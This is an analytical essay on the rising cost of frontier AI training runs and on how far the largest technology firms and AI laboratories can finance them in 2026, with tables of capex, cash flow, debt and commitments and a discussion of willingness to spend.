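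Jones's total of $15 million is higher mainly because he allowed $10 million for staff, whereas the study's proportions imply $2 million to $4 million. His figure would pay for 30 person-years at $330,000 a year, which is six years of work for 25 people who each give a fifth of their time. His $5 million for compute is close to the study's $4 million, but that is partly luck, because he priced a single run at close to rental rates and the study priced the whole development at amortised rates.

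Hardware for the whole development of GPT-4 cost $90 million, and the model has 284 credited contributors. At the same proportions, the total development cost would be $140 million to $190 million.

### The billion-dollar run

Across the 41 models, the amortised cost of a frontier training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, costs double about every nine months. Estimates based on rental prices and on acquisition costs both show growth of 2.5-fold a year. Excluding the models that Google trained on TPUs, whose costs are the least certain, raises the estimate of growth to about threefold a year.

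Cottier and colleagues extended this trend from GPT-4 and concluded that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The 25-fold rise from $40 million to $1 billion takes 3.7 years at the central rate. At the fast and slow ends of the interval, the cost reaches $1 billion in March 2026 and late 2027, respectively. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected it sooner, saying in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

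The best-documented large run since then is Grok 4, from July 2025. Its $490 million cost is roughly $250 million in amortised terms, if the average two-to-one ratio between the measures holds for xAI. The trend predicts $310 million for that month. Each estimate could be off by a factor of three or more, so Grok 4's cost is consistent with the trend. Amodei's forecast was at least a year too early for any run whose cost outsiders have been able to estimate.

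There is much less evidence for 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic tells investors that a training run may last weeks or months and cost "many millions of dollars", which would fit almost any estimate. The informal guess for the year's largest models is 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size would cost about $1 billion at Grok 4's cost per operation, or $2.2 billion by Denain and Wu's method, with 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Those are rental-type figures, and halving them gives an amortised cost of $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. The 2024 forecast may therefore come true on time, but this calculation depends on the guessed compute figure.

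### Where the rest of the money goes

A $1 billion training run would be a small part of what the leading laboratories now spend on compute. OpenAI's compute spending for 2026 is $50 billion, three times what it spent in 2025, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, reported by Epoch AI. A final run costing $1 billion to $2 billion would be 2% to 4% of the $50 billion.

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent ten times as much on other research compute in 2024 as on final training runs. For earlier models, Cottier and colleagues used a ratio of 1.2 to 4. The two ratios aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI's research compute also covers models it never released and basic research that serves several models. But a developer that releases new models every few months needs all of that work.

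Serving customers accounts for much of the rest. OpenAI had not yet begun selling access to GPT-3 when it trained the model, but in 2025 about half of its compute went to running finished models. The cost of running them grows with the number of users and the length of the answers, while the cost of the final training run is fixed once the run ends.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), the document a company must file before it sells shares to the American public, gives a more direct view of its costs. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. It reported that serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion (its "cost of revenue"), so this accounted for at most 27% of the compute bill, compared with at most 44%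 in the first half of 2025.

Anthropic does not publish a split of the other $6.57 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts free access to Claude at no more than $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, including final runs, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. If final runs took a tenth of that, as they did of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, Anthropic spent about $600 million on them in six months, or 7% of its compute bill. The company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the line between a final run and an experiment may be somewhat arbitrary even in its own accounts.

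Anthropic spent $18.81 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year, according to an amended November filing reported in Periodista Digital's *Anthropic se prepara para salir a bolsa tras crecer un 1200 %* (2026). Subtracting the first-half total leaves $9.86 billion for the third quarter, which is more than the first two quarters combined and equal to 58% of revenue. These figures exclude the company's future purchase commitments and leases, which Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts at $900.9 billion.

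The figures for the two companies differ a good deal in how far one can trust them:

| Spending on compute | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, final runs of released models, 2024 | $0.5 billion | Estimate by Denain and Wu |
| OpenAI, all research compute, 2024 | $5 billion | Estimate by Denain and Wu |
| OpenAI, cloud compute, 2025 | $16 billion | Press reports |
| OpenAI, all compute, 2026 | $50 billion | Brockman's testimony about planned spending |
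| Anthropic, all compute and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Disclosed |
| Anthropic, serving paying customers, same period | $2.38 billion | Disclosed as cost of revenue |
| Anthropic, free access, same period | At most $0.64 billion | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, training, research and internal use, same period | At least $5.93 billion | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |

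Published and leaked accounts give some support to the press reports. Before Anthropic published its accounts, journalists reported that its compute spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. The total Anthropic disclosed for the two quarters is within 1% of the sum of those figures. For OpenAI, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked accounts for 2025 that show $34 billion of costs. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. This is near the reported $16 billion, though some of the payments to Microsoft may have been for things other than compute.

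### GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4 compared

The purchase price of GPT-3's hardware depends on how long the training run took. If it took 33 days, the median for models in the 2024 study with a known training time, its 355 chip-years would have required about 3,900 V100s. With servers and networking, these cost about $24,000 each, or about $90 million in total. There is no comparable basis for estimating the purchase price of Grok 4's hardware or its total development cost. In the table, a tilde marks a figure derived from published estimates using the ratios and assumptions above, and a dash marks a missing figure.

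| Measure | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | Grok 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost of the final run | ~$1.8 million | $40 million (Cottier and colleagues) | ~$250 million |
| Cloud rental price of the final run | $4.6 million (Li) | ~$80 million | $490 million (Epoch AI) |
| Acquisition cost of the hardware | ~$90 million | $800 million (Cottier and colleagues) | — |
| Total development cost, with experiments and staff | ~$6–9 million | ~$140–190 million | — |

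## What the largest firms could spend

A firm can pay for a much larger training run by moving money within its existing budget, using more of its operating cash flow (the cash its business brings in before it pays for long-lived assets), borrowing, or selling new shares. Managers can rearrange a budget themselves and a board can decide how to use spare cash, but lenders and new shareholders will provide money only if they expect a return. In 2020 the big technology firms had hardly used any of these sources for large models. By the autumn of 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, was using all four.

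### Budgets and cash in 2020

Jones's argument relied on budgets alone. A training run 100 times the size of GPT-3's would have cost $460 million, or 2.3% of a year's capital spending at Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Their research budgets were about as large as their capital budgets, but much of the research money pays salaries, so capital spending is easier to redirect.

Operating cash flow would have paid for more runs. Alphabet's 2020 accounts show about $65 billion in operating cash flow and about $22 billion in capex. The remaining $43 billion would have covered more than 90 such runs. Alphabet spent $31 billion of it on share buybacks. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta (then called Facebook) together had about $170 billion in operating cash flow that year and spent a little under half of it on capex.

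Alphabet had also borrowed very little. It ended the year with about $14 billion of long-term debt and $137 billion of cash and securities. Its market value was around $1 trillion in mid-2020, so issuing new shares worth 1% of that would have raised about $10 billion. But it could have paid for a hundredfold run with the cash it already had, without borrowing or issuing shares.

### Budgets and cash in 2026

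The four largest owners of data centres, often called hyperscalers, plan to spend about $730 billion on capex in 2026. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German survey of the sector, gives $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $140 billion for Meta. LaC News24 (2026) gives slightly higher figures for Microsoft and Meta, for a total of $745 billion. Some of the money is for things other than AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's plan, up from $128 billion in 2025, also covers robots and satellites.

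A firm's free cash flow is its operating cash flow minus capex. For the twelve months to September, Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion, down from plus $14.8 billion a year earlier. Its free cash flow was also negative in the year to June 2022, at minus $23.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026).

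The same calculation is possible for Alphabet and Meta using their quarterly figures. The capex figures in the table aren't strictly comparable, because Amazon's is net of sales and incentives and Meta's includes repayments on some leases.

| Twelve months to September 2026, $ billion | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Capex plan for calendar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 168 | 211 | −42 | 220 |
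| Alphabet | 180 | 160 | 20 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 133 | 108 | 25 | 135–145 |
| Together | 481 | 478 | 2 | 550–570 |

The three firms spent almost exactly what their businesses brought in. In 2020 they had brought in more than twice what they spent.

The comparison for Microsoft has to be indirect. For the four firms' 2026 plans to fit within their combined operating cash flow, Microsoft would have to generate about $250 billion of that cash flow, or two thirds of its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. That is hardly plausible, so the plans almost certainly exceed the combined cash flow. Microsoft seems to be the least stretched of the four. It spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, less than analysts expected, and LaC News24 contrasts it with firms whose cash flow has turned negative.

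The position also changed more quickly than twelve-month totals show. Alphabet's capex rose in every quarter, from $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion a year later, according to company results reported in Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Operating cash flow in that last quarter was only $42.3 billion, so free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row. Meta's capex of $34.91 billion exceeded its operating cash flow of $32.79 billion, according to TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* (2026). The $2.12 billion shortfall was Meta's first since its 2012 stock market listing, according to finanzen.at's *Should Investors Buy the Meta Platforms Dip?* (2026).

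Part of Alphabet's shortfall is due to timing. Changes in inventory, unpaid customer bills, taxes and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of cash during the quarter, and without them operating cash flow would have covered capex. But even that amount would not cover the $63 billion to $73 billion Alphabet has to spend between October and December to reach its plan for the year. To reach its own plan, Meta has to spend $49 billion to $59 billion in the same months, at least 50% more than its operations brought in during the third quarter.

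Alphabet and Meta have also already made the easiest saving, which is to stop buying back their own shares. Alphabet spent $31 billion on buybacks in 2020, which it could have used for something else, but spent nothing on them in the third quarter of 2026. Meta spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025, but none of it in the last quarter.

### Borrowing

In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and the cloud company Oracle sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds, according to LaC News24. Investment grade means that rating agencies consider a default unlikely. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion this way in the third quarter, three times its cash shortfall. Meta had $83.7 billion of long-term debt at the end of June, up from about $59 billion six months earlier (Meta, 2026).

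The strongest firms could borrow a good deal more. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) reports an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that the four hyperscalers, Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, together had about $460 billion of direct debt in July. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together generate slightly more than that in operating cash flow in a year. If all six firms doubled their debts, they would owe less than two years of those three firms' operating cash flow.

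Moody's nevertheless warned that the capex plans could "threaten credit quality" at all six. It reasoned that firms which used to earn most of their money from software and services now have to own vast amounts of equipment and raise capital to buy it. The agency saw little danger to the four largest firms' investment-grade ratings for now. Oracle is much closer to losing its investment-grade rating. Moody's rates it two notches above junk, with a negative outlook, and S&P Global has moved it to one notch above. Oracle still plans capex of $90 billion to $95 billion in its current financial year and will borrow much of it. CoreWeave pays more in interest than it earns from operations.

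Forecasts for 2027 assume that lenders will provide far more. Bank of America forecasts hyperscaler capex of up to $1,163 billion and a cash shortfall of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24. These figures imply operating cash flow of about $1 trillion, twice what Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together bring in now. Microsoft accounts for some of the rest, but the forecast depends on these businesses growing rapidly. If they grow more slowly and capex doesn't change, the shortfall will be larger. Goldman Sachs expects the firms' debt to rise by another $400 billion in 2027.

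*Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) quotes a more cautious equity analyst, who expects $1.8 trillion of capex through 2028, about $600 billion more than the cash the four businesses will generate. But the plans for 2026 and Bank of America's forecast for 2027 already add up to $1.9 trillion. The analyst and Bank of America both expect spending to exceed cash, though they disagree about the scale.

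Much of the future cash is also already committed. Alphabet's quarterly report lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that have not yet started (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Together these equal almost six years of its current operating cash flow, though they run for many years and include things like video rights. Alphabet has also guaranteed up to $98.5 billion for other companies' data centres and power equipment. It pays only if those companies fail to, but lenders will take the guarantees into account.

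### Selling shares

Selling shares creates no debt and doesn't need a rating agency's approval. Alphabet raised $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter. Meta is creating a class of non-voting shares so that it can raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, raised more than either when it listed in June. The sale brought in $85.7 billion, including the underwriters' extra shares, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). SpaceX spent $48.1 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026 and plans to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the last three. The sale therefore raised about as much as SpaceX expects to spend on capex in the whole year.

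The most a firm could raise depends on its market value. At the end of October, after falling 12.3% in one day, Alphabet was worth roughly $3.6 trillion. If investors paid the same share price, selling new shares worth 5% of that would raise about $180 billion, nearly a year's capex at the 2026 rate.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have and what they owe

Anthropic and OpenAI have no advertising or retail business to pay for their research. They depend on investors and on revenue from their models.

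Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Net of what customers paid, it had used less than $10 billion of its investors' money. That suggests something other than a cash shortage had limited its compute purchases.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the public offering it had filed for in October had closed and raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Early reports, such as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), gave $81.3 billion because the underwriters had not yet bought their additional shares. Seven firms, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid a further $26.0 billion in a private sale. The company's proceeds from both sales, added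 to its June balance, come to about $250 billion before fees and any change since June.

Anthropic can also borrow, though on worse terms than the hyperscalers. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. It has a $15 billion credit line from banks. Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom have also agreed to lend it up to $77 billion through convertible notes, which the lender can exchange for shares. In other deals, a separate company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom guarantees the debt. Hindustan Times describes two of these deals, worth $35 billion and $63 billion.

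Against this stand enormous promises to buy. Reports of Anthropic's commitments range from just over $600 billion to about $900 billion, because they differ in what they count and in their dates. The filing contains at least three large items:

- Cloud agreements come to about $450 billion over seven to ten years, by the Wall Street Journal's count from a draft. Amazon's share is $110 billion and Google's $111 billion, and Anthropic must pay most of the total whether or not it uses the capacity.
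- Leases that Anthropic has signed but that have not begun came to $321 billion at the end of June, up from about $50 billion in December.
- Further capacity on Google's TPU chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031, will cost an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion.

The cloud agreements and the leases total $771 billion, close to Mowshowitz's "roughly $800b". The cloud agreements and the extra TPU capacity total between $575 billion and $600 billion, and the lower reports may have used a similar sum. All three items total about $900 billion. That nearly matches the $900.9 billion that Observer took from the amended November filing, but Observer describes its figure as purchase commitments and leases, so it may instead include contracts that Anthropic signed after June.

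Even spread over ten years, Anthropic's $771 billion in commitments comes to $77 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. It can meet the commitments only if revenue keeps growing or investors keep putting in money. Amodei has said that if you're off by just a year in predicting growth, "then you go bankrupt".

It is harder to establish how much money OpenAI has, because it is still a private company, has put off its own listing until 2027, and does not publish accounts. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, three and a half times its planned compute spending for 2026. Oracle's order book gives some independent evidence that the commitments are large. It totals about $664 billion, and a big part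 of it depends on a few AI customers such as OpenAI and Meta.

### The firm-level ratio

Alphabet's accounts allow a rough comparison of the four ways of paying. The borrowing figures are for a loan equal to one year's operating cash flow, and the share figures are for a sale worth 5% of the company's market value. The 2020 multiples are based on the $4.6 million rental price of GPT-3's final run. The 2026 multiples are based on $1 billion, the lower estimate for a final run of 10²⁷ FLOP. That amount of compute is an informal guess for the year's largest run.

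| Source of money at Alphabet | 2020 | Multiple of the largest run | Late 2026 | Multiple of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing capex budget | $22 billion | 4,800 | $200 billion | 200 |
| Operating cash left after capex | $43 billion | 9,300 | $20 billion | 20 |
| Borrowing | $65 billion | 14,000 | $180 billion | 180 |
| New shares | $50 billion | 11,000 | $180 billion | 180 |

Every multiple in the last column would be less than half as large using the higher estimate of $2.2 billion for the 2026 run, and about twice as large using Grok 4, the largest run whose cost outsiders have been able to estimate. The $20 billion of spare cash was measured over twelve months, and Alphabet has had none since the spring.

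Alphabet's capex grew ninefold in six years while the cost of the largest training run grew more than two hundredfold, so the ratio of capex to that cost fell from thousands to hundreds.

Comparing capex with rental prices makes the ratio too high, because capex buys hardware outright. GPT-3's hardware would have cost about $90 million to buy, so Alphabet's 2020 capex could have bought about 240 such clusters. The amortised cost of a 2026 run is about half its rental price, or $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. GPT-4's hardware cost twenty times the amortised cost of its training run. At the same multiple, the hardware for a 2026 run would cost $10 billion to $22 billion, and Alphabet's 2026 capex would buy between 9 and 20 such clusters.

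Jones asked how much larger a model one firm could build soon after deciding to. That depends on the ratio of the firm's budget to the cost of one final run, which had fallen by late 2026. In 2020, the hardware for a run 100 times the largest so far would have cost about $9 billion, well under half of Alphabet's annual capex. In 2026, it would cost $1 trillion to $2.2 trillion, or 5 to 11 years of capex. Even if the firm could rent the chips at today's prices, the run would cost $100 billion to $220 billion. The firm could still afford a run 10 times the largest so far. Renting the chips would cost $10 billion to $22 billion, and buying them would take six months to a little over a year of capex. The firm would spend somewhat less if it diverted chips it already owns.

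Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had operating cash flow of about 2.2 times their total capex in 2020, but only 1.0 times in the year to September 2026. That leaves them very little cash to increase AI investment faster without outside money, but any of them could still give one training run a larger share of what it already spends.

### Why most capex can't go into one run

Alphabet's $200 billion is an upper limit that no manager could reach, because much of the capacity is committed to customers. Amazon's cloud business has $578 billion of orders to fulfil, and Alphabet has a backlog of $567.7 billion. A cloud provider that took back chips for its own training run would break contracts with the customers whose payments justify the investment.

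Many of those customers are AI laboratories. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon, for example, will pay for the use of data centres that Amazon builds with its capex. Adding Anthropic's funds to Amazon's budget to estimate what the industry could spend on training would therefore count some of the same machines twice. Some of the money also circulates between firms, since Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google.

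Only about three quarters of Microsoft's capex goes on chips and servers. If the same is true of all four firms, their $730 billion would include about $550 billion of computing hardware. That hardware arrives gradually. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds. At that rate it installs about 2.3 million a year, but a training run that started in January could use only the chips already in place. A firm that later changes its plans also has to work around the chips, buildings and electricity it has already agreed to buy.

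Meta has the most freedom because it is the only one of the four without a cloud business and builds data centres mainly for its own use. The hardware for a training run the size of this year's largest would take 7% to 16% of its 2026 capex, and the hardware for a run ten times larger would take 70% to 160%. Meta could cover the smaller amount by reordering its own projects. To cover the larger one, it would have to give up most of its other computing plans for a year, including those for the advertising systems that earn its money, or raise more from lenders and shareholders.

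## Why firms spend less than they could

Meta's managers would give up most of a year's other computing plans for one much larger training run only if they expected the resulting model to earn more than those plans. Forecasters call the most that any actor would pay for one run in a given year "willingness to spend". Willingness cannot exceed capacity, and in 2020 it was far below it.

### Doubts about scaling

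A reader of Jones's argument asked why Google, whose researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, had not already trained a model like it. Branwen replied that, as far as he could tell, Google's two AI laboratories did not believe that scale was enough. *The Scaling Hypothesis* sets out the view they rejected, that neural networks acquire new abilities as they are trained with more data and compute.

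In Branwen's account, Google Brain wanted results that it could soon put into products, so it might build a very large translation model for Google Translate. DeepMind expected human-level AI to require something like a copy of the brain, with modules that researchers would have to invent and tune one at a time. It was in no hurry, because it had secure funding and thought rivals could not easily match its staff and code. OpenAI had less money and fewer people, and like a startup, it bet on scale when others rejected the idea.

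Another reader objected that a firm didn't need to believe any of this to build larger models. Models were already growing, hardware was getting cheaper, and bigger models plainly worked better, so disbelief could delay the large firms by only a few years. The objection turned out to be right. By 2022, Gwern Branwen thought DeepMind and Google Brain had both moved enormously towards scaling, DeepMind quickly and Google Brain somewhat more slowly. In a later retrospective, he described researchers who now found the gains from scale "boringly obvious". He suspected that organisation had become a bigger obstacle than disbelief, because both laboratories struggled to release products and kept losing researchers to startups.

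But doubt explains only part of the delay. Even after this change of mind, Google took until December 2023 to release a model that probably passed the hundredfold mark.

Some leading researchers still doubt that scaling is enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes some who think language models can never represent the world as people do, and others who think the problem is how developers train them. One of them calls the present an age of research again, "just with big computers". These sceptics also want large computing budgets, but they would spend the money on new methods before a much larger final run.

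### The billion-dollar bet

Jones's case for staking a billion dollars on a 70% chance of a trillion-dollar technology is an expected-value argument, and it ignores what happens to a firm that loses. One way to include the risk of ruin is to value money by its logarithm, which makes losing everything infinitely bad. Suppose a firm stakes a fraction *f* of its wealth and gets back *m* dollars for each dollar staked if the project succeeds. The bet is then worth taking if

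$$0.7\,\ln(1 - f + fm) + 0.3\,\ln(1 - f) > 0$$

| Share of wealth staked | Return needed per dollar if the project succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0.7% | $1.43 |
| 50% | $1.69 |
| 90% | $2.87 |
| 99% | $7.26 |
| 100% | No return is high enough |

A billion dollars was 0.7% of the cash and securities that Alphabet held at the end of 2020. For a bet that small relative to the company's holdings, the risk of ruin makes almost no difference, and Jones's argument still holds. The same bet is a bad one for a startup whose entire funding is a billion dollars, however large the possible payoff.

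The 70% figure is the weaker part of the case, because Jones took it from a sceptical reader's question and accepted it for the sake of argument. If success would bring the firm $10 billion, or 1% of the trillion, the bet breaks even at a 10% chance of success. Executives who thought that scale alone would not succeed could easily have put the chance below 10%.

Jones also compared betting now with never betting, but a firm could wait a year, pay about half as much for the same computation, and see whether a rival's larger model worked. Betting now makes sense only if a year's lead is worth more than the money saved and the information gained by waiting.

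Firms also have much more to lose now. A run 100 times the largest so far would cost at least $100 billion to $220 billion in late 2026, or 55% to 120% of Alphabet's yearly operating cash flow. Losing that much might not bankrupt Alphabet, but it would be disastrous for its shareholders, and a lab without a profitable parent might not survive it.

### Competition and profit

A firm might also hold back because it expects rivals to copy the result and compete away the profit. Jones doubted this would matter soon, because the new models would have so much work to take over from people and older systems.

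Anthropic's revenue supports him so far. It rose from $400 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026), and reached $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question* (2026). In 2025 the company earned about 63 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. The brokerage Ashika calculates that this rose to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and fell to $1.72 in the third, Business Today reports. Ashika estimates that Anthropic breaks even at $1.20 to $1.25, which looks too low, since the company made an operating loss in the third quarter.

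All this happened while OpenAI, Google and others were selling competing models. Amodei explained why he expects profits to last in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He compared the industry to a Cournot market, in which a few firms each decide how much to supply and the price adjusts. In the simplest version of that model, with identical firms and linear demand, *n* firms together earn

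$$\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}$$

of what a monopolist would. Three firms keep 75% of the monopoly profit and ten keep 33%. But if the firms sell identical products, have capacity to spare and compete on price, two are enough to bring profit to zero. Amodei's case therefore depends on models staying different from each other and on compute staying scarce.

He also gave a simplified example of a model that costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion after training costs. The company still loses money, because it is spending $10 billion on the next model. Patel objected that a laboratory that stopped training new models would keep its margins for only a couple of months. If Patel is right, competition gives a laboratory a reason to spend more on training, since profits last only while its model is among the best.

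Big Technology argues that cheaper models behind the frontier are now good enough for many products, and that businesses are sending routine work to them to control costs. As more customers do this, a much larger model may bring in less extra revenue.

### Buying compute before demand is known

Data centres take a year or two to build, so a laboratory has to order compute before it knows how much its customers will want. Amodei illustrated the risk in the same interview. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold annually. If that continued, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and the company could in principle order $1 trillion of compute a year to match. With five-year contracts, it would be committing to spend $5 trillion. He said that even revenue of $800 billion would then bankrupt the company. Revenue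 would be $250 billion, a quarter of the annual bill, if it grew fivefold a year, and $100 billion if the tenfold growth arrived a year late.

Patel found this hard to reconcile with Amodei's belief that AI systems as capable as Nobel laureates were probably one to three years away. He argued that if customers were slow to use such systems, the systems could start companies or do AI research themselves, so even $5 trillion of compute would be worth buying. Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less sure about the revenue, which might lag by one to five years. A new drug, for example, still has to be tested in trials and manufactured.

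Amodei's other answer was that returns diminish. If a lab with $100 billion of compute raises the share for training from 50% to 70%, it can train a model with 1.4 times as much compute. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, that lowers the loss by less than 2%. By Amodei's stylised figures, the extra $20 billion of compute could instead serve $60 billion of sales.

Those figures also show how little control a laboratory has over its training budget. It commits to a total first, and demand then determines how much compute is left for research:

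| Sales | Compute serving customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

The middle row is Amodei's example, and the other two apply the same ratios. A lab that overestimates demand has more compute left for training than it planned, and one that underestimates demand has less. The size of next year's largest run may therefore depend partly on errors in this year's demand forecasts.

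In 2026 Anthropic ordered too little compute. Its revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter, whereas tenfold annual growth would have brought it to about $42 billion by mid-August. The company had to buy more compute at short notice and at higher prices, which it could survive, but it could not have survived ordering ten times too much.

A firm's risk from a computing contract depends as much on the terms as on the amount. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), Anthropic must pay roughly 80% of its obligations whether or not it uses the capacity. But it can cancel most of an agreement for SpaceX capacity, worth up to $84.5 billion, with 90 days' notice. The right to cancel moves the risk of weak demand to the supplier, so a laboratory that could get this right in more contracts could afford to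 order more capacity.

Suppliers that carry such risks usually want a customer to commit to buying before they build. The Information reports that the cloud company Nebius can borrow using Meta's credit because Meta has agreed to take any chips that Nebius doesn't sell. A developer planning an unusually large training run has no customer for the result yet, so it or its shareholders must bear the risk.

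Some laboratories are less cautious than Anthropic. In December 2025 Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks (Observer, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sounds Alarm on A.I. Firms’ ‘YOLO’ Spending*, 2025). OpenAI had signed deals worth more than $1 trillion that year. These differences matter for forecasts because the size of the largest training run depends on whichever laboratory is willing to spend the most.

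### Trial runs

Even a firm that has decided to spend the full amount has good reason to build up to it in steps. Suppose a billion-dollar run has a 30% chance of failing for some technical reason, and a run a tenth of the size would reveal the problem. The trial costs $100 million and saves an expected $300 million, but it delays the full run.

Jones noted that networking 500,000 chips is a different problem from networking 500, and that testing the methods for doing so might take longer than months. One of his readers suggested that developers might have to train a model with a hundred billion parameters before they could learn how to train one with a trillion. Google's record is consistent with this, since it trained PaLM before Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which used about 20 times as much compute.

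Scaling laws reduce the need for trials because developers can predict a large model's loss from much smaller models. But small runs can't expose faults that appear only when very many chips work together.

### Two economic estimates

Epoch AI's GATE model estimates how much the world should invest in AI, given what automation could be worth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that its estimate for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. The five largest American investors in AI infrastructure spent $381 billion on capex that year.

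*GATE* (2025) models a loop in which investment buys chips and research, which increase the compute available for AI. More compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people now do, so output rises, and part of the increase is reinvested in AI. In the model, an imaginary social planner chooses the investment that maximises households' consumption over time.

The result is large mainly because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do all their work, reaching that point six months sooner would be worth very roughly $25 trillion. The planner can therefore justify huge spending years before it produces much.

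Epoch AI's researchers think it extremely unlikely that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, as their model predicts. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, calls the immediate jump in investment unrealistic. It attributes the jump partly to the assumption that AI without a body can replace people in every task, when many jobs would also need robots. The model also leaves out any shortage of training data.

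Potlogea and Ho also tried to explain why actual investment is so much lower. Investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15% when they gave the planner a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks and also allowed for research benefits that investors can't capture. The allowance made almost no difference by itself, but it applies to the returns on research, so it doesn't test whether competition would keep the buyers of compute from earning a return. They mention expected regulation, taxes and investors' conformism as other possible causes, and say they can't identify the main one. They still conclude that the world probably invests too little, leaving aside any harm that AI might do.

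Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work in the other direction. They assume that firms are investing sensibly and ask how much more productive AI must have become to justify the money. In their model, the amount of capital a firm wants is proportional to productivity. The five firms invested $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year and this spending just replaced it, they owned $620 billion of capital. Actual and forecast capex for 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. That sum has to cover wear in the first year, the expansion to the new level, and wear on the larger stock for three more years. If *g* is the factor by which productivity rises, then

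$$2452 = 620\,\big[\,0.25 + (g - 1) + 3 \times 0.25\,g\,\big]$$

which gives *g* ≈ 2.7. If productivity in the AI sector rises by less than this, the investments lose money. Done separately for each firm, the calculation gives 2.0 for Amazon, 3.1 for Alphabet and 6.1 for Oracle. Even without further advances, a factor of 2.7 would add about five percentage points to economic growth by 2030.

The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and about 45% of the total is an estimate for 2027. More importantly, the method measures what managers seem to believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter cite the overbuilding of fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s as a precedent. Firms in a winner-takes-all race may also each build for a market share that they can't all have. But cautious managers, or firms protecting a monopoly, would invest less than the technology justifies, and the true factor would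 then be higher.

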